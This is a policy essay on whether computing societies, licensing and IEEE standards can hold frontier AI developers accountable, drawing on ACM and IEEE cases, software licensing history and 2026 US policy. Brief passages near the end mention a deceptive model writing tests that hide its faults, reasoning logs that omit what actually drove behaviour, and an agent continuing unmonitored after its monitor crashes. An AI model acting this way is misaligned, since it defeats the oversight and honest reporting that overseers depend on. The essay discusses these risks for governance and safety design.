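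When IEEE does act, its decisions can hold up in court. In 2024, it removed Min Wu as president of its Signal Processing Society and barred her from leadership positions through December 2027, after finding that her statements had harmed another member's reputation. Wu sued, and in December 2025 a New York appeals court unanimously sided with IEEE (FindLaw, *In re Min Wu v. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*). The court treated IEEE's bylaws as a contract with its members. It considered whether IEEE had followed its own procedures and reached a rational conclusion, not whether the judges would have decided the same way. Wu was not entitled to a hearing, because the bylaws do not require one for removal from office.

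A society that follows its rules is therefore in a fairly strong legal position when it disciplines its own members. The obstacles to a case about AI safety arise before any legal challenge, as an example shows.

### A complaint about a risky release

Suppose a vice president at a frontier developer approves the public release of a model when the company has completed only half its tests of whether the model helps untrained people make biological weapons. Eight months later, a newspaper prints a leaked message in which the vice president tells the testers to stop. A biologist who reads it complains to ACM and IEEE, since the vice president is a member of both.

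IEEE would almost certainly reject the complaint at the outset because the release was the business of a member's employer and unrelated to IEEE's activities. If nobody had yet misused the model, IEEE could also reject the complaint on the ground that the danger was only a potential issue.

ACM's rules leave more room, but the complaint could still fail at several points. Under the 2022 policy, it would be about two months late. The release date was public, but outsiders could not have known that the tests were incomplete until the leak. The chair could waive the limit and probably should, since companies can easily keep such facts secret for six months.

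The chair could still decide that the company or a regulator had a more substantial interest, or defer the complaint because someone had sued the company over the release. Waiting for the lawsuit would be reasonable, but a serious incident at a frontier developer is likely to lead to lawsuits or official inquiries, so ACM could end up deferring the complaints that mattered most.

ACM would next have difficulty getting evidence. In Li's case, investigators could draw on the conference's records. Here the company would hold the test results, messages and minutes of the release meeting, and could refuse to hand them over. The testers might be willing to talk but would risk their jobs. The vice president could argue that the leaked message left out a later meeting at which the company's safety staff agreed that the completed tests were sufficient. Without the records, ACM could not easily tell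 whether this was true.

Even with all the records, ACM would have to decide whether the code forbade the release. The vice president might argue that the company was monitoring the model closely after release, and the code can accept frequent reassessment as an alternative to holding a system back. Under the 2022 policy, the Council also had to find a lack of integrity or some other good reason to act. That would be harder to show for an executive who misjudged a risk in good faith than for one who falsified a report. The vice president might also point out, correctly, that the chief executive could have stopped the release but chose not to.

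The complaint would have to pass five steps: the time limit, the decision to take the case, the inquiry, the interpretation of the code and the final vote. If it had a three-in-four chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it would succeed less than a quarter of the time. These odds are illustrative, and I don't expect the steps to be independent, but with so many steps a complaint can fail without anyone acting in bad faith.

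Suppose ACM nevertheless expelled the vice president. Professional membership costs about $100 a year, and anyone can now read Communications of the ACM for free. The vice president would lose a vote in ACM's elections, some discounts, and perhaps the chance to serve on its committees, but would keep the job, salary and company shares, whereas a surgeon who loses their licence usually loses most of their income.

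ACM can make someone permanently ineligible for its awards, including the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and can take away senior grades of membership. These penalties might matter to the few eminent scientists who run a company's research. For most executives, the main effect of expulsion would be embarrassment, and only if other people heard about it.

### Secrecy and the risk of a lawsuit

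ACM usually keeps its findings confidential. Under the 2022 policy, it could announce the Council's vote to members, but it expected participants to keep the proceedings secret from everyone except their lawyers and immediate family. Breaking that confidentiality could itself violate the code. ACM described its public statement about Li as an exception, which the Council had specifically ordered.

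In 2021, the Council set up a committee to consider whether ACM should disclose more. Its draft policy would have let ACM give community leaders the names of people who had committed serious violations, and inform those people's employers. The committee argued that conference organisers cannot protect people from a harasser they do not know about, and that visible enforcement would deter some misconduct and encourage others to report it.

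According to the 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, a large American law firm reviewed the draft and advised that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". Leaving out names would not remove the risk if people familiar with the events could work out who was involved. The lawyers also noted that ACM had no duty to identify known harassers, and that its rules already allowed some disclosure in cases of serious harm. Other societies disclosed less than the draft proposed.

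The committee was also worried because even limited, confidential disclosures had leaked, and some communities had shunned offenders well beyond the official penalty. This would make it harder for people to return after a minor offence, and ACM wants most such people to return. Wolf lists the ethics committee's consultation on the policy as finished in March 2024.

These concerns would be greater in the vice president's case. Truth is a defence to defamation in the United States, but ACM would have to defend a contested judgement about risk, possibly without the company's records, against someone whose employer could pay for excellent lawyers. ACM could afford to fight one such case, but its volunteers might still prefer to send a confidential letter, which would avoid the lawsuit and leave the vice president's reputation intact.

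ACM could reduce the risk by publishing an anonymised opinion explaining that a release is a violation if certain kinds of tests are unfinished. This would give members a precedent. ACM would have to wait long enough or change enough details to prevent anyone from identifying the company, which would be difficult because there are only a few frontier developers.

### Bans from publishing

Control over journals and conferences gives a society more power than expulsion does, because it also covers people who never joined. All authors, editors and reviewers for ACM's publications agree to follow its publication policies. A five-year publishing ban could end the career of a doctoral student or young professor in computing, since conference papers count heavily in hiring and promotion. ACM may also tell an offender's employer about the violation.

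ACM has built a Violations Database to enforce these bans. Before it existed, ACM had found its sanctions hard to enforce. SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group for human–computer interaction, told its members that conference chairs and other organisers must check each potential volunteer against the database. If the check finds an active sanction, an ACM official confirms that the match is correct. The chair does not learn what the person did or how long the ban lasts. SIGCHI also described plans for automatic checks on paper submissions.

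The database cannot cover venues ACM does not run, and much of the most important AI research appears elsewhere. Independent organisations run NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences. IEEE co-sponsors CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and AAAI runs its own large conference. A researcher banned by ACM could still present at all of these unless the organisers agreed to recognise one another's bans.

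The publication rules don't cover the conduct at issue either. ACM processes publication complaints only about work it has published or is considering. A researcher could approve a reckless release and write an honest paper about the model without breaking any of these rules. A conference that wanted to use publishing to influence AI safety would have to make safety part of what it reviews.

### NeurIPS's experiment with ethics review

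In 2020, NeurIPS, which is run by its own foundation, required every author to include a statement on the broader impact of the work, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Technical reviewers could flag papers that raised ethical concerns, and reviewers with expertise in ethics then examined them. After ethics review, the organisers rejected four of about 9,500 submissions and accepted seven others on condition that the authors made changes.

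The next year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" and explain why. Ethics review grew considerably, with technical reviewers referring 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers meant this review mainly to help authors improve their papers, and rejection remained rare. NeurIPS later adopted a code of ethics, and in 2024 it began rejecting papers without review if they omitted the checklist.

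The experiment shows that a conference can change what thousands of researchers write within a year. Authors who wanted a place at NeurIPS had to address the question, whatever they thought of it. But it is easy to write about harm without much thought, and four rejections in 9,500 submissions is about one in 2,400. The later checklist made perfunctory answers even easier, although it was more practical for the many theoretical papers with no obvious social effects.

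Timing also limits this kind of review. Conferences typically consider papers months after the research is finished, and by then a company may have released the model. Reviewers can ask for a better account of the tests, but rejecting the paper does not withdraw the model. Review before publication works better when the paper itself is dangerous, for example because it describes a method for removing a model's safeguards.

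### IEEE and Huawei

The clearest example of a society restricting a whole company's staff arose from trade sanctions, not ethics. On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department placed the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 affiliates on a trade blacklist. IEEE then stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. According to Asia Times, they could remain on editorial boards but could not handle papers while the sanctions lasted. It quotes an IEEE email warning of "severe legal implications" if IEEE kept using them.

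Chinese researchers reacted within days. Zhang Haixia of Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and Zhou Zhihua, who headed Nanjing University's AI college, protested publicly, Sixth Tone reported. The China Computer Federation, an IEEE partner society, cut ties with IEEE and planned to remove some IEEE journals from its list, according to the South China Morning Post.

IEEE lifted the restriction on 3 June after the US government cleared it to do so, according to the Wikipedia article *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*. The protest probably made IEEE seek clearance faster, but without clearance it would still have faced the legal risk that led to the restriction.

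The episode shows that a society can act against a company's employees quickly, with no hearing and no finding that any of them did anything wrong. It also split IEEE's membership. Most members live outside the United States, and many of them saw the restriction as an American policy imposed on an international scientific body. A ban on the staff of a frontier developer could provoke a similar split, and the society would have no government order to cite as justification. Such a ban would also punish junior researchers for their executives' decisions, and a society that excluded one company for commercial reasons could face a challenge under antitrust law.

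### What a ban is worth to a company that publishes less

Frontier developers need journals and conferences less than they once did. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023 with a technical report on its own website that omitted the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing and was holding back some of its generative AI research for six months. Companies now commonly publish their own documents describing new models. Societies cannot block these documents, and a publishing ban would not delay a model's release.

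A ban would also punish the wrong people. Much of what frontier developers still publish is safety research, including work on how to test models and how to understand what happens inside them. The researchers who do this work would lose the most, while those who build the products and decide when to release them may not have submitted a paper in years. If a society banned a company's staff in response to a reckless release, it could reduce the amount of safety research published without making the company more careful about its next release.

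Bans on individuals still have some value. Many researchers at these companies came from universities and may want to go back, and a long ban would make that difficult. New recruits also often care about being able to publish. Companies sponsor conferences partly to meet promising students, so organisers can offer them more than a place in the proceedings. Organisers could, for example, accept sponsorship only from developers that publish the results of their dangerous-capability tests. This condition would apply to the company itself, and organisers could check compliance by reading the published results, without 800 hours of investigation. A developer could still choose to recruit elsewhere.

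## Licensing the people who build AI

An engineer who lost a compulsory licence would also lose the job, which doesn't happen to someone expelled from ACM. This is why people who propose making AI developers answerable so often cite medicine and civil engineering. The computing profession has already debated licensing software engineers, and the debate ended with a state licence that few people wanted and a national exam that was offered for six years.

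### Four kinds of permission

People use the word "licensing" for several arrangements, which differ in who controls them and in what they make illegal.

| Arrangement | Who grants it | Who can withdraw it | What is illegal without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to practise | A state board | The board, usually after a hearing | Doing the work |
| Protected job title | A state board or, in Canada, a provincial regulator | The same body | Using the title |
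| Voluntary certification | A society, company or testing body | Whoever granted it | Nothing |
| Licence for a company or model | A government agency | The agency, within limits set by statute | Training, selling or releasing a model |

Certification can also cover products, as IEEE's scheme for AI systems does.

To be licensed as a Professional Engineer in the United States, a person typically needs an accredited degree, four years' experience, references from other engineers and passes in two exams. The licence is compulsory mainly for people who offer engineering services directly to the public or who submit designs for buildings and roads to a state agency. Many states also restrict use of the title "engineer". Texas has barred people without a licence from using it as a professional designation since 1937, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* in Communications of the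 ACM.

### Texas, ACM and the software exam

In June 1998, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers voted to license software engineers. It asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what an exam should cover. The two societies had been working together since 1993 to establish software engineering as a profession, but they disagreed over the request. ACM's Council resolved in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000, ACM withdrew from the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to promoting licences.

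In a position statement, ACM (2002) said that the public would take a licence as an authoritative assurance that its holder could produce consistently reliable software. ACM's Council thought the field knew too little to give that assurance. It added that a field can be a profession without licensing.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on licensing, made the fullest case against it in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM). Many of their objections concerned the exams. All candidates had to sit an eight-hour paper on engineering fundamentals, including chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and preparing for it would take time away from studying software. The examiners used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had legally challenged subjective grading, and Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test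 the judgement that safety-critical software requires. The exams also took about three years to update.

Their more serious objection was that a licence would not protect the public even if the exam were good. Companies write almost all safety-critical software, and nearly every state exempted engineers employed by a company. The law would therefore have covered consultants and teachers but not the people who program pacemakers.

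Supporters of licensing started from the danger that software could pose. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in aircraft and medical devices, so the reasons for licensing other engineers now applied to the people who wrote it. Donald Bagert, who had advised the Texas board, made a more tactical argument in *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers*, published in Communications of the ACM. Bagert reasoned that almost every state had a board with a legal duty to restrict use of the term "engineering", so one of them was bound to take up software eventually. He wanted people in computing to help write the rules, and thought this had worked in Texas, where the board had at first seemed to regard software engineering as a branch of electrical engineering.

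The two sides were partly answering different questions. Bagert could be right that societies should help shape a licence that is coming anyway, even if Knight and Leveson are right that it would not make software safer.

The early results favoured the sceptics. By May 2002, Texas had 44 licensed software engineers, helped by a rule that let people with at least 12 years' experience skip the exams. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, Rice computer scientists Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi reported that the licence had had "practically no effect", good or bad. They wrote that no student had asked them about it in four years. Rice had, however, renamed its software engineering course "software construction".

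Texas closed the experience-only route in 2006, and until 2013 applicants had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. IEEE's Computer Society and its American policy arm, IEEE-USA, worked with the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers to develop a software exam. Ten state boards had to write in support before the national examining council, NCEES, would approve the exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. A 2014 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, *Licensing Professional Software Engineers*, describes ACM as officially opposed to licensing and IEEE as officially in favour, with members of both divided.

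NCEES first held its software engineering PE exam in 2013, and 81 people took it in the first five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 it decided to end the software engineering exam, which it held for the last time in April 2019.

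Tim Miller, who ran the council's exams, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates if the state boards were not regulating the profession. An employee of Google or Microsoft gained no legal right by passing, because the industry exemption already let them do the work. The exam's failure therefore shows that an optional licence has little appeal, but it is much weaker evidence about a compulsory one, which the United States has never tried for software.

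### Job titles in Canada and registers in Britain

Canada gives its engineers more control over their profession. Provincial and territorial laws make engineering self-governing and give its members the exclusive right to practise. Around 2000, the national council of engineering regulators was in dispute with computer scientists over who could use the term "software engineering". An account in Communications of the ACM argues that the central question was whether software engineering should be an institutionalised profession at all.

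The regulators later turned to job titles. Alberta's regulator went to court to stop Jobber, a software company in Edmonton, from calling unlicensed staff "software engineers". In 2023 a judge refused, finding that the staff were not practising engineering in the legal sense, and the province soon changed its law to allow the title. Even if the regulator had won, Jobber could have called the same people "developers" and left their work unchanged. For the same reason, protecting a title would not stop an AI developer from releasing a model.

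In 2023 the British Computer Society (BCS) called for everyone in a high-stakes AI role to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics. It repeated the call after the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software had led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of branch managers. BCS already awards chartered status to IT professionals and can revoke it, but employers seldom require it.

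### The case for licensing frontier staff

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) argues that AI engineering should become a true profession, with licences for those who build commercial systems. A licence can restrain a frontier developer only if there is an agreed body of knowledge to test applicants on, an identifiable person is responsible for the dangerous decision, the state enforces the rule, and the developer cannot avoid it by moving the work elsewhere.

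ACM objected to licensing in 1999 because the field lacked agreed knowledge, and that objection applies with more force to frontier AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that several legal definitions of a frontier model failed to capture "reasoning" models, which developers improve through extensive further training, because legislators drafted the definitions before such models existed. An exam on training methods would go out of date just as quickly. The best reply is to examine skills that change slowly, such as designing tests with meaningful results, securing computer systems and recording what nobody has tested. Such an exam would be useful, but passing it would show only that someone can gather and report evidence competently, not that they can tell whether a model is safe.

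Responsibility is also hard to assign when hundreds of people built a model. Knight and Leveson asked whether a software licence would cover designers, coders, testers or project managers, and found no good answer. Construction law deals with this by requiring a licence only for the person who authorises a bridge's design for submission to the state, however many people work on the bridge. A statute could create a similar role at an AI company. The company might give the job to someone junior who could take the blame but not stop the release, so the statute would also have to give the licence holder access to the evidence and the power to refuse to authorise the release.

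Enforcement depends on political will, and the record is poor. When Knight and Leveson wrote, Oklahoma had never enforced its rule that teachers of engineering design must hold licences. Legislatures that exempted the engineers who program medical devices might also exempt those who train AI models. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a small office could check on them all. States also handle most occupational licensing, so California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could act without Congress unless a federal law forbade it.

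Opponents of the Texas licence warned that it would drive companies away. Bagert knew of no evidence by 2002 that it had, but the licence required almost nothing of companies, so they had little reason to leave. A licence that could delay a product worth billions of dollars would give them a much stronger reason, and a developer can train a model in almost any country with enough electricity and chips. A state could respond by regulating sales, requiring a licensed engineer's approval before anyone offered a model to its residents, wherever the developer had trained it. This would cover most commercial releases, but not a model that a company uses only internally in another country or one whose weights someone abroad has posted online.

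Political will looks like the hardest of the four to secure. A well-drafted statute could deal with much of the rest, but legislators would have to be willing to pass it.

### A signature before release

Suppose a state forbids the release of a frontier model until a licensed engineer has signed off on it. A developer gives this job to its head of testing, who has a model due for release on Monday. In May, the team finished testing whether the model would help users with biological weapons. The company then trained the model for two more weeks to improve its coding, and nobody has repeated the tests.

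Whether the engineer can honestly sign depends on what the signature certifies. No careful person could certify that a frontier model is safe, because nobody can yet establish this. ACM had this worry about licences in 1999. A more workable statement would cover facts that the engineer can check: that the team ran a named list of tests on the version the company intends to release, that the report includes every result, that the safeguards it describes are switched on, and that the engineer has listed any remaining doubts. The engineer could not sign that statement here, because the team tested an earlier version. The managers might argue that two weeks of training on code could hardly have taught the model any biology, and they may well be right, but the engineer would still be certifying tests that the team had not run on this version. Repeating the tests might take a few days.

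An engineer signing before a training run could attest to less because the model would not exist yet. The engineer could confirm that the company had secured the computers, chosen points at which to stop and test, and named someone with the authority to halt the run.

Under such a rule, the chief executive could not overrule an engineer who refused to approve a release, but could still cancel one that the engineer had approved. The company could try to get around a refusal by finding another engineer who would approve the release. To discourage this, the state could make the company file every refusal with the licensing board and show the reasons to the next engineer, who would have to answer them in writing. A salaried engineer who owns company shares would still have strong reasons to approve the release. An outside engineer would be more independent but would know less about the model.

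AI systems now write much of the code, which changes what an engineer's signature can guarantee. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A civil engineer who signs a drawing has usually supervised the work behind it. By contrast, a software engineer reviewing 300 lines an hour would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read a release with a million lines of new code.

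The engineer would therefore have to attest to the checking process rather than to the code. They could confirm that people had read the most important parts, such as the programs that run the tests and the controls on who can copy the weights. For the rest, they could report how many errors were found in a random sample. They should also say whether the model, or a closely related one, had written any of the tests used on it, because a deceptive model could write tests that hide its faults from the engineer.

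### Malpractice, with or without a licence

A licensed engineer who carelessly signs off on work can lose the licence, and injured people can sue for malpractice, or professional negligence. Software engineers have largely escaped such claims. According to Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, American courts have almost universally refused to hold them to the standards of doctors or lawyers. Knight and Leveson wrote that courts usually refused because software engineering is not a licensed profession.

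Knight and Leveson saw engineers' personal liability as another argument against licensing. Insurance in some professions already cost up to $50,000 a year in 2002, and they feared that juries and insurers would decide what counted as good engineering. For frontier AI, pressure from insurers might help, since they could refuse to cover an engineer who signed off before the tests were complete. But no engineer could pay for a disaster that caused a billion dollars of damage, so the company would have to be liable too.

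Bryan Choi, a scholar of law and computer science, has considered whether courts should treat AI builders as professionals. Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?* quotes Choi's argument that negligence law usefully directs scrutiny at the people who build and manage the systems. In *AI Malpractice*, however, Choi (2024) favours strict liability for the near term, which would make developers pay for harm their systems cause even if they were careful. As AI becomes an ordinary part of society, Choi would have courts apply the malpractice standard to work that requires judgement and on which experts disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on a baseline.

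A licensing exam needs expert agreement, but Choi would apply the malpractice standard where that agreement is missing, so courts could treat AI builders as professionals long before anyone could examine them. The drawback is that malpractice law usually defers to what competent members of the field do. If every frontier developer skipped a certain test, an engineer who also skipped it would have a good defence. A society's published guidance could weaken that defence by showing that the field expected more. Under strict liability, the guidance would matter much less because the developer would be liable either way.

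Sharma notes that Choi stops short of recommending that the state professionalise the field in advance. A licensed engineer might prevent harm that a lawsuit would address only afterwards.

### Licensing companies and models

Most of the recent proposals would license the company or the model instead of the engineer. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

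The United States then got something close to such a system without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and expressly barred interpreting it as a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market until July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for official approval before a general release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the policy analyst Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing.

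No computing society has ever imposed a sanction nearly as costly as removing a company's best product from sale. But the rule behind that removal is unclear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reports that the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, and that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The legal basis is also uncertain. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without a new statute or existing authority, and the order cited none. A developer that wants to comply can only ask officials what they want, and officials can treat its rivals differently.

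Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more orderly version in June 2026, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) developed it into five principles for legislation. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test every frontier model. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. This would settle the question of internal launches, which the codes of ethics leave open. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

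The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would likewise license the inspectors. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations" to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give inspectors a reason to report problems, which an engineer employed by the developer may lack.

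The bill's prospects are poor for now. It lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

Ball would make the arrangement voluntary. Government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball would certify developers rather than individual models because models change almost weekly, while a company and its safety practices last longer. The legal protection gives developers a reason to take part, whereas engineers had no such reason to take the software exam. Developers would value that protection more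 under Choi's strict liability than under today's law. The main risk is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the certifiers would still compete for the business of a few very large developers.

Computing societies could play a modest part in such schemes. The FRONTIER Act would require would-be inspectors to describe their staff's technical qualifications, and the Commerce Department could choose to accept a society's certificate as evidence. IEEE, which has already helped write one exam, could write another for people whose employer's licence might depend on the result. A society that wanted to carry out inspections itself would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, which would be awkward if it relies on AI companies to sponsor its conferences.

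## Technical standards

An inspector needs something definite to check a product against. Boiler inspectors in the United States work from a code that a professional society, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, has published for over a century. A technical standard could serve AI inspectors in the same way and include the definitions and thresholds that ACM left out of its code of ethics. IEEE's standards apply to products and organisations, whether or not the person in charge is a member.

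### How IEEE makes a standard

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which runs IEEE's standards programme, sets out its procedure in the *Standards Board Operations Manual*. An IEEE standards committee submits a project authorisation request, which states the scope and purpose of the proposed standard. If the Standards Board approves the request, a working group has four years to finish the standard, although the board can grant extensions. The group's meetings are open to anyone interested. Its members are unpaid, need not belong to IEEE, and must disclose their employers.

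The draft then goes to a ballot. Anyone with an interest in the subject can join the balloting group by paying the fees that carry voting rights. Depending on the project, the voters are individuals or organisations, with one vote each. No single category of interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, abstentions must stay below 30 per cent, and at least 75 per cent of those voting for or against must approve. A vote against counts towards that last figure only if the voter explains the objection. The public also has 60 days to comment. The drafters must answer every comment, and voters can vote again on any substantive change. The board then confirms that the group followed the procedure, and the standard stays active for ten years.

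These rules make it easier for one interest group to block a standard than to pass one. A category with a third of the votes can't pass a draft alone, but it can defeat one, because that takes only slightly more than a quarter of the votes. The balloting group for IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical design, had 77 people, so 20 firm objectors could have stopped it. Staff of AI developers could do the same to a draft on dangerous capabilities. IEEE's rules against dominance by one interest would give the board grounds to intervene if those staff coordinated, but not if they only agreed.

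According to IEEE SA (2022), drafting a standard usually takes six months to more than three years, and balloting takes six months to more than a year. IEEE 7009, the *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, took about seven years, longer than usual. The board authorised the project on 15 June 2017, and IEEE published the standard in July 2024 (IEEE SA, 2024). Google researchers had posted the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, three days before the project began.

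IEEE can work faster on less contentious subjects. IEEE SA's *IEEE Approved Draft Standard for Inference Optimization Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers running language models efficiently, went from authorisation to approval in 18 months. For very new technology, IEEE offers a "trial-use" standard, which expires after three years unless the committee converts it into a full one. A trial-use standard goes through the same ballot as a full one, so it saves little time, but voters may find a temporary standard easier to accept.

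### IEEE 7000: building values into design

In 2016 IEEE launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, which led to a series of standards numbered from 7000. The first, IEEE 7000, describes a process for deciding which values a product should respect and turning them into engineering requirements.

Suppose a company is designing an AI assistant that decides which hospital patients a doctor should see first. Under IEEE 7000, it would start by describing how the hospital will use the assistant and whom it will affect. It would then ask patients, nurses and others which values matter to them, and rank the answers. Next, it would write requirements that serve those values. For fairness, it might require that waiting times for equally sick patients not differ by language. The company would then look for ways the design could fail these requirements and choose controls to prevent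 those failures. Throughout, it would keep records and share information about its choices with the people concerned. To conform to the standard, it would have to show that it had carried out these processes, with records tracing each value to the design feature that serves it.

The standard does not specify how good the result must be. According to its IEEE catalogue entry (2021), it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. It is also poorly suited to general-purpose models. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition, requires companies to consider the values of the culture where they will deploy the system. The hospital's assistant is used in one setting, but a frontier model may write software in one country and give medical advice in another, and its developer can't consult everyone it affects.

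### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 comes closer to a test a product can fail. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which they helped to write, in *IEEE P7001*. The draft scores transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether a product has the feature a level requires.

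For accident investigators, a robot reaches level 1 if it has a device that records what happened around it. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of its sensor readings, its users' commands and its own actions. At level 3, the log follows an existing standard format and includes high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools that help investigators visualise the log. For users, level 1 requires a manual, level 2 requires an interactive guide, and level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" At level 4, the robot can also answer questions about what it would do in other circumstances.

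A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI system at the start of every conversation would probably qualify, whatever else it could do. Winfield and colleagues accept that calling such a system "compliant" would be misleading, and want companies to report the score for every group. Their example is a fictional robot teddy bear, which scores 1 for the general public and 2 for everyone else.

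The higher levels would be more useful for frontier models. Certifiers can require source code and everything else they need to reproduce the developer's tests, as well as details of the training data, but few developers would give outsiders that much. Level 4 for investigators is harder to judge. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) can write down its reasoning as it works, and a company could store that text as the log of reasons. But the standard requires transparent information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its behaviour.

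The working group deliberately set some levels beyond what companies could do at the time, but it did not account for possible long-term advances such as artificial general intelligence. It expected to update the standard when necessary.

### IEEE 7009: failing safely

A fail-safe mechanism leaves a system in a safe state when something goes wrong, as a lift's brakes do when its cable breaks. IEEE 7009 applies this idea to autonomous systems. IEEE describes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, and gives instructions for improving an unsatisfactory design. To conform, a company would have to build fail-safe mechanisms and test them using these procedures.

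An AI agent may be moving a firm's files to a new server when the program monitoring it crashes. A weak design would let the agent continue unmonitored. A better one would stop it, and an even better one would restore any half-moved file before stopping the agent. Engineers can test how a design responds by crashing the monitor on purpose.

According to Wallace in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the drafters drew partly on a collection of published research, which they released with the standard. In November 2024, IEEE authorised a follow-on project, P7009.1, on how to intervene when a system behaves anomalously (the "P" marks an unfinished project). *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists it as forthcoming.

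### Certification and uptake

IEEE also certifies products through its CertifAIEd programme. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* describes four phases. First, the company and IEEE's authorised experts agree on what to assess. They then identify the ethical risks and the criteria that apply. Next, assessors check the product against those criteria, using evidence that the company supplies in a "Case for Ethics". Finally, if an independent certifier is satisfied, the product receives a mark and an entry in a public registry. Products that an IEEE-licensed assessor has examined without full certification can get a cheaper listing.

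Vienna was the first city to earn the mark, according to IEEE. The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, which are reasonable concerns for software that handles citizens' data. But a model could do well on all four and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

There appear to be no published figures on how many organisations conform to IEEE 7000, 7001 or 7009. A company can use any of them without telling IEEE, so conforming organisations would be hard to count. Some of the visible use is in research. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports an experiment whose designers based a robot's explanations on IEEE 7001. It is also unclear whether any frontier developer has sought the CertifAIEd mark.

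Frontier developers seek certification when customers ask for it. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that an accredited auditor had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard requires a company to assess its risks and assign responsibility for them, but lets the company decide which risks to accept.

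### IEEE's newer work on models and agents

IEEE has many projects on general-purpose AI. P3395, which it authorised in September 2023, is the closest to frontier safety. According to IEEE SA's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, the project addresses "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's" and will set out a strategy for reducing these risks. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised its well-known 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks around the same four categories.

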